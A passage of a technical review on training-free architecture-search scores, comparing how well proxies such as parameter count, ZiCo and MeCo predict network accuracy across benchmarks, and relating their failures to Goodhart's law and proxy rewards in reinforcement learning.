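Results from the same search space were very similar. Krishnakumar and colleagues found one cluster for the NAS-Bench-201 tasks and another for the macro level of TransNAS-Bench-101, where the networks differ in depth and width. They propose using the scores to measure how similar two benchmarks are. Because the results cluster, the 28 benchmarks amount to fewer than 28 independent tests. They cover five search spaces and 13 distinct tasks, and half of the benchmarks come from one set of indoor photographs. For nine of the 28, only 200 trained networks were available.

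Most of these search spaces exist only for research. To check a practical one, Krishnakumar and colleagues scored 100 networks from FBNet, a space of about 10^21 designs for efficient image classifiers. FLOP count again had the highest correlation, at 0.65, compared with 0.50 for SynFlow.

### Vision transformers on shifted data

A network may also be given new data after training, when its weights no longer change. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 3,000 vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. The networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on eight datasets with altered or unusual images. The study compared nine scores, including parameter count and FLOPs, using Kendall's correlation.

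| Score | Designed for | Ordinary ImageNet | Average of eight shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | – | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| FLOPs | – | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| DSS | accuracy of transformers | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| AutoProx-A | accuracy of transformers | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| CroZe | robustness of convolutional networks | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SNIP | accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GraSP | accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.15 | 0.12 |
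| MeCo | accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Jacobian | robustness of convolutional networks | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The two simple counts outperformed all the elaborate scores on both ordinary and shifted data. CroZe and the Jacobian score come from earlier work on adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to small changes chosen to mislead it. That specialisation did not help here, perhaps because most of the eight shifts are not adversarial.

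The margins between the leading scores are small. The networks come from three groups of 1,000 that differ in overall size, and the results vary a lot between groups. For parameter count on ordinary ImageNet, the average is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.33. A lead of 0.02 over DSS could easily disappear with another choice of groups. The accuracies are also somewhat uncertain, because Ho and colleagues took all the weights from supernets. They cite evidence that such networks perform as well as separately trained ones, but this does not guarantee that the networks are ranked correctly, and one-shot estimates misrank many networks in the DARTS space.

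The averages also hide large differences between the shifted datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Parameter count | AutoProx-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic and other renditions | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-P | sequences of small perturbations | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 0.43 | 0.36 |
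| Stylized ImageNet | photographs in altered styles | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-O | unfamiliar images that the network should detect | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-C | blur, noise, weather and similar corruptions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet-D | difficult images from an image generator | -0.08 | -0.07 |

On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, parameter count predicted accuracy better than it did on ordinary ImageNet. On ImageNet-D, all nine scores had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's creators keeping only the images that were hardest for models, many of which were distorted or showed objects in unrealistic places.

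Parameter count ranks the networks identically on all of these datasets, so the differences in this column reflect how much the true rankings change. A gap of 0.68 in Kendall's correlation between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D means that at least a third of all pairs of networks are ordered differently on the two datasets. The two true rankings therefore have a correlation of at most 0.32 on average, and no fixed ranking could exceed 0.66 on both.

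Ho and colleagues also studied what makes a large transformer more accurate on shifted data. The embedding dimension, the number of values that represent each patch, mattered most. Among the medium-sized networks, with depth and the other settings held nearly constant, its correlation with accuracy was 0.65. Depth had only a weak effect. They then enlarged a standard transformer in different ways, trained each version on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on ImageNet-R.

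| Version | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 87.5 | 41.6 |
| Larger embedding dimension | 98.6 | 48.3 |
| Larger inner layers | 101.7 | 42.6 |
| More layers | 115.9 | 37.8 |

The version with the most parameters was the least accurate, so parameter count seems to predict accuracy in this search space partly because networks with a larger embedding dimension also have more parameters. It would predict accuracy less well in a space where size depends mainly on depth.

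### Search spaces that vary size and search spaces that vary wiring

The choice of candidate networks can matter as much as the data. In September 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 19 scores on four spaces. In three of them, the networks differ in wiring and operations. In the fourth, the size version of NATS-Bench, only the layer widths differ. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations, averaged over the tasks in each space.

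| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101, cell level | NATS-Bench, size version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| FLOPs | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SNIP | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| MeCo | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.55 | -0.89 |

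(Yang, Wang and colleagues print absolute values. They name MeCo as one of two scores whose correlation is negative in the size space, and the table restores its sign.)

They describe a cross-over in which scores that track size do well where width varies and lose much of their value where wiring varies, while scores based on how an untrained network responds to its input do the opposite. This pattern is a tendency with clear exceptions. AZ-NAS fits it, doing better than parameter count in all three wiring spaces and worse in the size space. NASWOT, their main example of a structural score, fits less well. Its performance does drop in the size space, but it is only slightly better than parameter count on NAS-Bench-201 and worse in the other two wiring spaces.

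MeCo is the extreme case, which is one of the best scores on NAS-Bench-201 but ranks the networks in the size space almost in reverse. Choosing networks by their MeCo score there would select some of the least accurate ones.

Which measure of size works best also depends on the search space. Parameter count works much better than FLOPs in the size version of NATS-Bench, but FLOPs did better in the ResNet-type space that Ning and colleagues tested.

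The method that Yang, Wang and colleagues propose scored above 0.71 in all four spaces, but it was competitive in the size space only because of its brief training step.

### Early results on language models

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores they had used for images could also rank language models. They used NAS-Bench-NLP, a table of recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and were common before transformers replaced them. The best of these scores was jacob_cov, with a correlation of 0.31. Earlier work had reported 0.56, but the team could not reproduce that value in five implementations.

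The networks' errors on held-out text after only eight epochs of training predicted their final performance better than the training-free scores did, with a correlation of about 0.92. The differences between the designs were therefore large enough to measure, but the training-free scores did not capture them.

Some scores could not be computed for certain types of network. Two components of AZ-NAS are undefined for recurrent networks because they require the feature maps of an image model, and SynFlow yields no finite value on the attention layers of vision transformers. Such failures are easier to notice than a wrong ranking, unless the software returns zero instead, as it does for SynFlow on some TransNAS-Bench-101 tasks.

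### Conditions under which a score fails

Parameter count provides the cleanest evidence because computing it involves no random inputs and no implementation details that could go wrong. The table lists comparisons in which it lost much of its correlation after a change in the goal, the data or the candidate set, although in every case something else changed too.

| Change | From | To | Correlation of parameter count | What else changed |
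|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | scene classification | autoencoding | 0.72 to 0.05 | output layers and measure of quality |
| Data, with new training | CIFAR-100 | spherical CIFAR-100 | 0.73 to 0.00 | image size |
| Data, without new training | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | 0.46 to -0.08 (Kendall) | number of classes |
| Candidate set | NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10 | NAS-Bench-101 on CIFAR-10 | 0.75 to 0.40 | training recipe |

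These side effects are unlikely to explain the drops seen when the goal or data changes, because those drops are large and similar ones occur in several datasets. Evidence that the candidate set matters also comes from more than one comparison. Fisher's correlation on spherical CIFAR-100 was 0.07 in one space and 0.50 in another, and MeCo's correlation changed sign. But no study has varied the candidate set while keeping the training recipe exactly the same.

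The training method can also have a large effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues include results for 200 vision transformers trained with and without distillation, in which a network also learns to imitate another network's outputs. On a dataset of flower photographs, parameter count correlated with accuracy at 0.45 after ordinary training and 0.86 after distillation. On Chaoyang, a set of medical images, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.43. Each comparison used the same networks and images, so even a result for one task holds only for the training method used.

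A fourth condition, which is an inference, is that the visible property stops limiting performance. Extra weights help only while a network is too small for its task. After that, other design choices determine which network is better, so a size score no longer predicts performance. This would explain the near-zero correlations on autoencoding and spherical CIFAR-100, but the studies did not test whether those networks were already large enough.

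Ning and colleagues found indirect support in the DARTS space, where replacing a skip connection with a large convolution helped less often in the largest networks. Other results fit less well. In the size version of NATS-Bench, parameter count has a correlation of 0.88 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.72 on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and size would be expected to matter more on a harder task. Levelling off alone also doesn't explain the correlation of -0.24 for DARTS networks on spherical images, where larger networks tended to do worse. A direct test would be to train one wiring pattern at many widths on the new task and look for the width at which accuracy stops rising.

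### Cases in which size does transfer

Network size remains a useful predictor across many tasks. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues on NAS-Bench-201, parameter count had correlations with accuracy of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and 0.69 on the reduced ImageNet. In the much larger DARTS space, its correlation with predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.48 for AZ-NAS and 0.19 for SynFlow.

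Parameter count also did comparatively well on transformers, as it had on convolutional networks. For the 200 vision transformers, its correlation averaged 0.45 over seven combinations of dataset and training method, compared with 0.40 for L-SWAG, a score designed for transformers, and 0.22 for AZ-NAS. Only a method that had used true accuracies to choose its component scores did better, at 0.48. On ImageNet, however, parameter count's correlation was only 0.23.

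Nearly all of these successes involve classifying photographs, and the candidates differ in size. Recognising different kinds of objects in photographs probably rewards similar designs, so the true rankings stay similar and a single ranking can serve for all of them. The jigsaw task is a partial exception because it involves no object classes, yet parameter count had almost the same correlation there as on object classification (0.44 and 0.45 over all 4,096 networks). A change of goal therefore does not always make a size score useless, and people cannot reliably judge whether it will from how different two tasks look.

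## How these failures relate to Goodhart's law

Most of the failures described so far appeared in random samples of networks, before anyone had searched for high scores. Whether Goodhart's law covers them depends on how one reads the law, and its wording has changed a good deal since 1975.

### From monetary policy to a general saying

In 1970, the Bank of England published a study of the demand for money (how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates). Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, had found that this relationship was fairly stable for both narrow money and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result to argue that it should end its direct limits on bank lending and manage the money supply through interest rates alone.

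Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that his equation for broad money broke down after the limits ended in 1971, because broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. His equation for narrow money held. Similar equations broke down in most developed countries, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

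Goodhart turned this observation into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney. He wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. One of her examples resembles the problem of similar candidates, because an upper second-class degree becomes less useful for telling students apart as it becomes the expected result.

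The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law. It may predate Goodhart's, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell described contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test results and who taught the pupils answers to questions from the test.

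Campbell's law depends on people responding to incentives, and so does the British case, which Goodhart blames largely on the banks' new freedom to compete. That freedom led them to offer much better interest on deposits. Network designs don't respond to incentives, so applying Goodhart's law to them requires a finer classification of causes.

### Four mechanisms

In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal G and its proxy M to collapse. In their basic setting, someone keeps only the candidates for which M reaches a threshold. They distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

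The regressional mechanism needs only an imperfect proxy. Its simple model is

M = G + normal(μ, σ²),

where the second term is random noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lucky error, so its G is likely to be less impressive than its M. If a size-driven score has a linear relationship with accuracy and a correlation of 0.75, networks three standard deviations above average in score are only 2.25 above average in accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable. It does not make the score useless, because average accuracy still rises with the score.

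In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes M into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been too simple all along, with errors that were small in the ordinary range. Or it may change at some value a:

G = M + x for M ≤ a, and G = M + y for M > a.

A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is one of their examples. Network size may also become a less reliable proxy for accuracy above some limit. In the DARTS space, adding a large convolution helped less often in the largest networks. SNIP is a clearer case because it correlates positively with accuracy across NAS-Bench-201 but gives its highest score to a cell with exploding gradients.

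The causal mechanism involves changing candidates instead of choosing among them. One form is intervening on a shared cause of the score and accuracy, such as size. If an engineer enlarges every design until it just fits a phone's memory, size no longer varies, so the score and accuracy can correlate only through other features. Another form is manipulating the metric, such as by adding convolutions on a branch that never reaches the output, which raises parameter count and leaves accuracy unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining form, intervening on a step between the goal and the metric, has no obvious counterpart here, because accuracy after training cannot influence a score computed before it.

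The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, G_R is the regulator's goal and G_A is the agent's. The regulator's metric is G_R + X, and the agent favours candidates with a high G_A · X. When the regulator selects for a high metric, candidates with a high X survive, and the agent has ensured that these tend to have a high G_A. In architecture search, the agents would have to be people, such as researchers who benefit from publishing a high correlation.

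A size-driven score fits best with a case that Manheim and Garrabrant treat separately, in which the user overlooks a shared cause X:

M ~ normal(X, σ_M²) and G ~ normal(X, σ_G²).

Let X be network size, with a variance of 1, and let σ_M² = 0.1 and σ_G² = 0.5. The overall correlation is 1/√(1.1 × 1.5) ≈ 0.78, but among networks of the same size it is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting a fixed X resembles the extremal mechanism, because the regime has changed. The model does not fully explain the experiments on networks of equal size, where selecting by NASWOT gave worse networks than selecting at random.

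### The narrow and the broad reading

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's narrow definition, a Goodhart effect occurs only when optimisation causes the relationship between a proxy and its goal to collapse. Poor ranking within a size group and failure on a new task do not qualify, because both appeared in random samples of networks and so are measurement faults that existed before any optimisation. MeCo's nearly reversed ranking in the size version of NATS-Bench is also a measurement fault, since it existed before anyone used MeCo to select networks.

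On the broad reading, the law covers any proxy that fails when people rely on it. Goodhart's history gives this reading some support. His 1997 wording is about a government that "seeks to rely on" a regularity, and his equation for broad money broke down before Britain published monetary targets in 1976. The Bank had relied on the equation to justify a change of policy but was not yet steering broad money towards a published figure.

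The broad reading also matches the user's experience. Researchers usually validate a score on networks of mixed sizes and a standard task, while a user may have a fixed memory limit and a different task. When a score that looked reliable fails in use, it matters little to the user whether optimisation caused the failure.

A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the Bank's own action changed the banks' behaviour, whereas using a score does not change how networks of equal size compare. The narrow reading is also more useful for working out what is wrong with a score, because it separates Goodhart effects from faults of measurement. A fault of measurement shows up when the score is tested on a random sample of candidates on the user's intended task, and selecting less strictly won't remove it. Selecting less strictly does reduce a Goodhart effect, which such a test may miss.

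### How selection exposes an existing fault

The two kinds of failure occur together when a user selects the highest scores. The table shows how the share of NAS-Bench-201 cell pairs with equal parameter counts changes as the user keeps only the largest networks.

| Cells kept | Number | Share of the space | Pairs with equal parameter counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,625 | 100% | 8.5% |
| Three or more 3×3 convolutions | 1,545 | 9.9% | 26.9% |
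| Four or more | 265 | 1.7% | 38.1% |
| Five or more | 25 | 0.16% | 56.0% |

Parameter count cannot order any pair in the last column. This matters little over the whole space, but it affects more than half of the comparisons among the 25 largest cells. Selecting the largest cells removed most of the pairs that parameter count could order, without changing how any two cells compare.

The score could never rank cells of equal size, but selection makes this fault matter more. The loss of correlation among the selected cells is a Goodhart effect even on the narrow reading of Goodhart's law. For a score that tracks size less exactly, the correlation will fall less sharply, because other features still vary among the large networks.

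### How quickly the correlation fades

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how selection affects the correlation in a simple model:

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is an error independent of the goal. If ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal, the overall correlation is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). They keep the fraction α of candidates with the highest M and ask what happens to the correlation as α shrinks.

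If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation among the selected candidates approaches zero extremely slowly. The table applies the formula for restriction of range to two overall correlations. The last column shows how many standard deviations the selected candidates' average goal value is above the overall average.

| Candidates kept | Correlation, if 0.90 overall | Correlation, if 0.75 overall | Average goal, if 0.75 overall |
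|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Top 50% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 2.53 |
| Top one in a million | 0.36 | 0.21 | 3.71 |

Stricter selection keeps paying off here, even though the score becomes worse at ranking the candidates that remain.

The outcome changes if large errors are more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang next consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. Once the threshold exceeds 1, every selected candidate needs a positive error to reach it. The expected excess of an exponential error is the same over any such threshold, so candidates with low goal values overshoot on average by as much as those with high ones. The correlation is then exactly zero, and raising the threshold further neither helps nor harms the goal. They call this a weak Goodhart's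 law.

With power-law errors, whose density falls off as x^(−β), the expected excess grows with the size of the error required. For a high threshold m, a selected candidate with goal g has an expected measure of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 4 and m = 3, the expected measure of a candidate that passes is 4.5 if its goal is 0 and 4.0 if its goal is 1. The worst candidates need the largest errors to pass, so they end up with the highest measures on average. The correlation between goal and measure turns negative, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal first rises and then falls back to the average of all candidates. The result also depends on the goal's distribution. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top candidates approaches 1.

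El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the heavy-tailed case to derive a rule of thumb that selecting a fraction smaller than α = √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, the smallest safe selection is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is of little use for training-free scores because it comes from a theorem about very small errors and gives a fraction above 100% for correlations below 0.71. The table shows that there is no such limit when errors are normal.

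One of their simulations shows that choosing the highest-scoring candidate from a finite set can also give a very poor result. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting that scored highest on it reached only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

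### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence between the error and the goal is a strong assumption, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that results can be much worse without it. In their worst case, errors have heavier tails for worse candidates, and the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence more closely and distinguishes four outcomes.

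| Outcome | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | the correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | the correlation goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | the average goal approaches its minimum |

They find the benign outcome when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, whatever the covariance between the two. The goal and the measure are then jointly normal as well, so the dependence between goal and error matters only through its effect on the correlation between goal and measure, and the table of fading correlations still applies.

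Their other example combines an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. This produces a strong Goodhart effect. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent model would suggest. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how often large errors occur.

### Whether the assumptions fit a table of networks

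Among other differences from these models, a published table of networks is finite, which limits how strict selection can become. The top 0.1% of NAS-Bench-201 is about 16 networks, and under the normal model, a score with an overall correlation of 0.75 would still have a correlation of 0.28 among them.

Accuracy also has a ceiling, while the tail of the error depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale for the proxy. SynFlow's enormous range on NAS-Bench-201 looks like an extreme case of heavy tails, but taking the logarithm of SynFlow shrinks the tail drastically and leaves the selected networks unchanged. The average accuracy of those networks doesn't depend on the scale, so it is safer to examine.

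One could instead convert each score into a predicted accuracy. The prediction and the true accuracy would both lie between 0% and 100%, so the error could not follow a power law indefinitely. A few large errors at the top of the ranking can still cause a similar failure, as happened with SNIP's highest-scoring cell.

Independence fails for a score driven by size. In the model with an overlooked shared cause, the score is M = X + e_M and the goal is G = X + e_G, where e_M and e_G are unrelated. The error is then M − G = e_M − e_G, and its covariance with the goal is −σ_G². If everything is normal and σ_M² is below 1, this is a special case of Majka and El-Mhamdi's first result, and the outcome is benign because selecting higher scores keeps leading to larger and, on average, better networks.

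That conclusion requires an endless supply of larger networks. In a real search space, X has a maximum. Once all the selected networks are close to it, a higher score reflects only e_M, which is unrelated to accuracy. The average goal then levels off at the typical accuracy of the largest networks, which is below that of the best network, so the outcome is weak instead of benign. Parameter count on NAS-Bench-201 looks much like this, since the networks it selected on CIFAR-100 were clearly less accurate than the best one.

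### Proxies in reinforcement learning

The models above assume a fixed set of candidates. In reinforcement learning, a program instead adjusts its policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when that reward is only a proxy. They built small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, and made proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one. As they optimised each proxy more strongly, the true reward first rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

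This share depends on the environments and on how far the proxies were from the true reward, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is elsewhere. It does show that a decline is far from inevitable, even with a partly random proxy. Researchers have also measured a rise and fall in language models trained against a learned reward.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes every policy a point in a region with flat sides. Total reward is a linear function of that point. Suppose the region is two-dimensional, with x between -1 and 1 and y between -3 and 3, and that the proxy is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2. Starting from (0, 0), moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest leads diagonally to (1, 1), and the true reward rises from 0 to 0.5. Since x cannot increase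 further, the only way to keep raising the proxy is to move along the edge to (1, 3). The proxy then doubles from 2 to 4, but the true reward falls to -0.5.

The angle between the two rewards determines how much the true reward can decline. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector avoids a decline, where θ is an upper limit on the angle. In the example, the angle is about 72° and the critical rate is 1.34. The rule stops the climb at (1, 1), where the gain per unit drops from 1.41 along the diagonal to 1 along the edge. In their experiments, stopping early prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, which a user may not have.

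The maximum network size in a search space is like the edge in this example, although a table of networks has no such simple geometry. Once a search reaches the largest networks, it can raise the score only through other features. Accuracy then levels off if those features don't affect it and declines if they harm it, as exploding gradients do.

### NAS-Bench-201 as a possible target

Goodhart's law could also apply to how researchers judge the scores. A score's correlation with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 is a proxy for its usefulness in other search spaces. If designers adjust their formulas until that correlation is high, it may become a poor predictor of how well the score works in those spaces.

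A designer could easily do this without any dishonesty, by trying twenty variants of a formula and publishing the one with the highest correlation. Part of its lead would come from a chance fit to this space, which is the regressional mechanism again. Even a single adjustment can change the correlation a lot. The size correction of Peng and colleagues doubled the correlation of plain parameter count on NAS-Bench-101.

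The monetary case suggests looking for such an effect by comparing the chosen measure with one that nobody relied on. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart notes that countries tended to choose whichever monetary measure had looked most stable. Some decline was likely from that choice alone, because the best past performer has usually been lucky. But if luck were the only cause, the chosen measure would have ended up about as good as the others. The case is persuasive because broad money, the measure chosen in Britain, did worse than narrow money, which nobody had relied on.

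Parameter count can serve as the equivalent of narrow money because it has no formula to adjust. The table uses figures from Yang, Wang and colleagues to show how much lower each score's correlation was in two other search spaces than on NAS-Bench-201.

| Score | Drop on NAS-Bench-101 | Drop on TransNAS-Bench-101, cell level |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| SNIP | 0.38 | 0.07 |
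| SynFlow | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| NASWOT | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| MeCo | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.22 | 0.29 |

If designers had increasingly fitted their scores to NAS-Bench-201, the newer scores, MeCo and AZ-NAS, should drop more than parameter count does on other benchmarks. They drop more on TransNAS-Bench-101 but less on NAS-Bench-101. SNIP and SynFlow were developed for pruning, not fitted to NAS-Bench-201, yet both drop more than parameter count does on NAS-Bench-101. A large drop is therefore weak evidence that a score was fitted to NAS-Bench-201.

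AZ-NAS also remains the best of these six scores in both other spaces, so a high correlation on NAS-Bench-201 still helped predict performance in spaces where wiring varies. It did not predict performance in the space where only width varies, but MeCo could fail there because its formula responds to width in the wrong way, even if it was never fitted to the benchmark.

A new table of trained networks that no designer had seen would provide stronger evidence. It would point to a Goodhart effect if scores published after NAS-Bench-201 became standard dropped more on the new table, relative to parameter count, than older scores did, and ended up no better than the older ones. Records of the variants that designers tried and discarded would provide even more direct evidence. If the published variants beat the discarded ones on NAS-Bench-201 but not on the new table, selection on the benchmark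 would be the likely cause.

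## Searches that maximise the score, and attempts to repair it

Most of the evidence so far comes from published tables, where researchers look up each network's score and accuracy. A search in a large space instead generates new designs step by step and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it can reach more extreme designs than any in a random sample. Such searches have found very good networks, but often only after researchers limited the size of the candidates or corrected the score.

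### Searches driven by a score alone

Zen-NAS, from 2021, searched for networks with a high Zen-score. Ning and colleagues credit it with efficiently finding networks that matched the best ImageNet accuracy of the time. In 2023, the ZiCo paper reported that ZiCo was the first single score to beat parameter count consistently, but Yang, Wang and colleagues found that this did not hold in every search space.

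Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization in Sequence-to-Architecture Latent Space for Zero-Shot NAS*, went further in October. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to turn the design of a building block into 32 numbers. Bayesian optimisation then fitted a statistical model of how the score depends on those numbers and used it to pick each new design. The search scored 10,000 designs in eight hours on one GPU. Týbl and Neumann then trained a single network, which took 32 hours on eight GPUs.

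The table compares the result with other networks of 24 to 27 million parameters, all trained with the same recipe.

| Network | Origin | FLOPs (billions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | established design | 9.0 | 75.19 |
| EfficientNet | established design | 6.0 | 80.52 |
| CoAtNet | established design | 8.4 | 80.58 |
| Vision transformer | established design | 18.4 | 80.64 |
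| AZ-NAS | training-free search | 19.0 | 80.39 |
| Zen-NAS | training-free search | 18.6 | 80.48 |
| ZiCo | training-free search | 9.7 | 80.85 |
| UniNAS-A | training-free search | 9.0 | 81.15 |
| Týbl and Neumann | training-free search | 9.1 | 81.51 |

Three of the five searches beat every established design. The networks from Zen-NAS and AZ-NAS were about as accurate as EfficientNet but needed three times the computation.

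Týbl and Neumann's score combines several training-free measurements. They rescale these and remove the correlations between them before adding them up, so two measurements of nearly the same thing don't count twice. Random search with this combined score found a network with 79.6% accuracy. Bayesian optimisation with the same budget of 10,000 designs found one 1.9 points more accurate, so optimising this score harder improved accuracy. When Týbl and Neumann optimised only VKDNW, the strongest single measurement, accuracy fell to 77.2%. They give no result for random search with VKDNW alone, so it is unclear whether strong optimisation lowered accuracy or VKDNW was a poor guide from the start.

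The search also relied on two safeguards. The first was a penalty that Týbl and Neumann subtracted from the score of any network with *n* parameters:

exp(|log(n / n\*)| / ρ) − 1,

where n\* is the target size and ρ sets the strength. With ρ = 1, a network 10% above the target loses 0.1 and a network twice as large as the target loses 1. Týbl and Neumann warn that the search would otherwise tend to find larger networks instead of better ones. They also didn't train the network with the highest score. They chose the one at the 99th percentile of those within the size budget, passing over as many as 100 higher-scoring designs, because they found the very top scores unreliable.

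### ZiCo's drift towards deep, narrow networks

A search with a limit on parameter count can still change other visible properties, such as depth and width. *ZiCo-BC* (Bhardwaj, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used ZiCo to search for ImageNet networks of the EfficientNet type. Most of the networks ZiCo favoured had the maximum depth the search allowed and few channels per layer. Bhardwaj, one of the critics here, had helped to create ZiCo.

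The formula explains the drift. For each weight θ, ZiCo divides the average size of the gradient by its standard deviation across batches of images. It adds up these ratios within each layer, takes the logarithm, and adds up the layers:

ZiCo = Σ_l log( Σ_θ mean(|∇θ|) / sd(|∇θ|) ).

Adding a layer adds a whole term to the outer sum, whereas adding weights within a layer only raises the value inside a logarithm. If every ratio is 1 and every layer is a 3×3 convolution with C input and C output channels, each layer contributes log(9C²).

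Bhardwaj and colleagues correct the score by subtracting a penalty for each layer:

ZiCo-BC = ZiCo − β Σ_l log( H_l W_l / √C_l ),

where H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's output and C_l is its number of channels. The penalty grows with depth and shrinks as layers get wider. The table works this out for three invented networks whose layers all have 14×14 outputs.

| Network | Weights | ZiCo | ZiCo-BC, β = 1 | ZiCo-BC, β = 2 |
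|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, 64 channels | 737,280 | 210 | 146 | 82 |
| 40 layers, 45 channels | 729,000 | 392 | 257 | 122 |
| 40 layers, 16 channels | 92,160 | 310 | 154 | -2 |

Doubling the depth at nearly the same parameter count raises the ZiCo score by 87%. Even the network with an eighth of the weights scores higher than the first one. In this example, β = 1 almost removes the smaller network's advantage and β = 2 reverses it, but the deeper of the two large networks still scores higher than the shallower one under both settings.

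In real searches, the correction recovered the lost accuracy. The next table shows the results for ImageNet classification and for Cityscapes, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene and is scored on the mean overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Task | Network | Time per image (ms) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 0.90 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | found with ZiCo | 0.82 | 76.8 |
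| ImageNet | found with ZiCo-BC | 0.80 | 77.7 |
| Cityscapes | FFNet, a human design | 8.35 | 79.70 |
| Cityscapes | found with ZiCo | 7.02 | 78.62 |
| Cityscapes | found with ZiCo-BC | 7.44 | 79.71 |

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because the two searched networks are about equally fast. On Cityscapes, the corrected search chose a slightly larger and slower network, which may explain part of its advantage.

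Bhardwaj and colleagues also report that the correction raised ZiCo's Spearman correlation in the size version of NATS-Bench from 0.91 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.76 to 0.79 on CIFAR-100. These gains are weak evidence about the depth bias, because all networks in that space have the same depth and the same output sizes. The correction there only adds (β/2) Σ log C_l, which rewards width, and wider networks in that space tend to be better.

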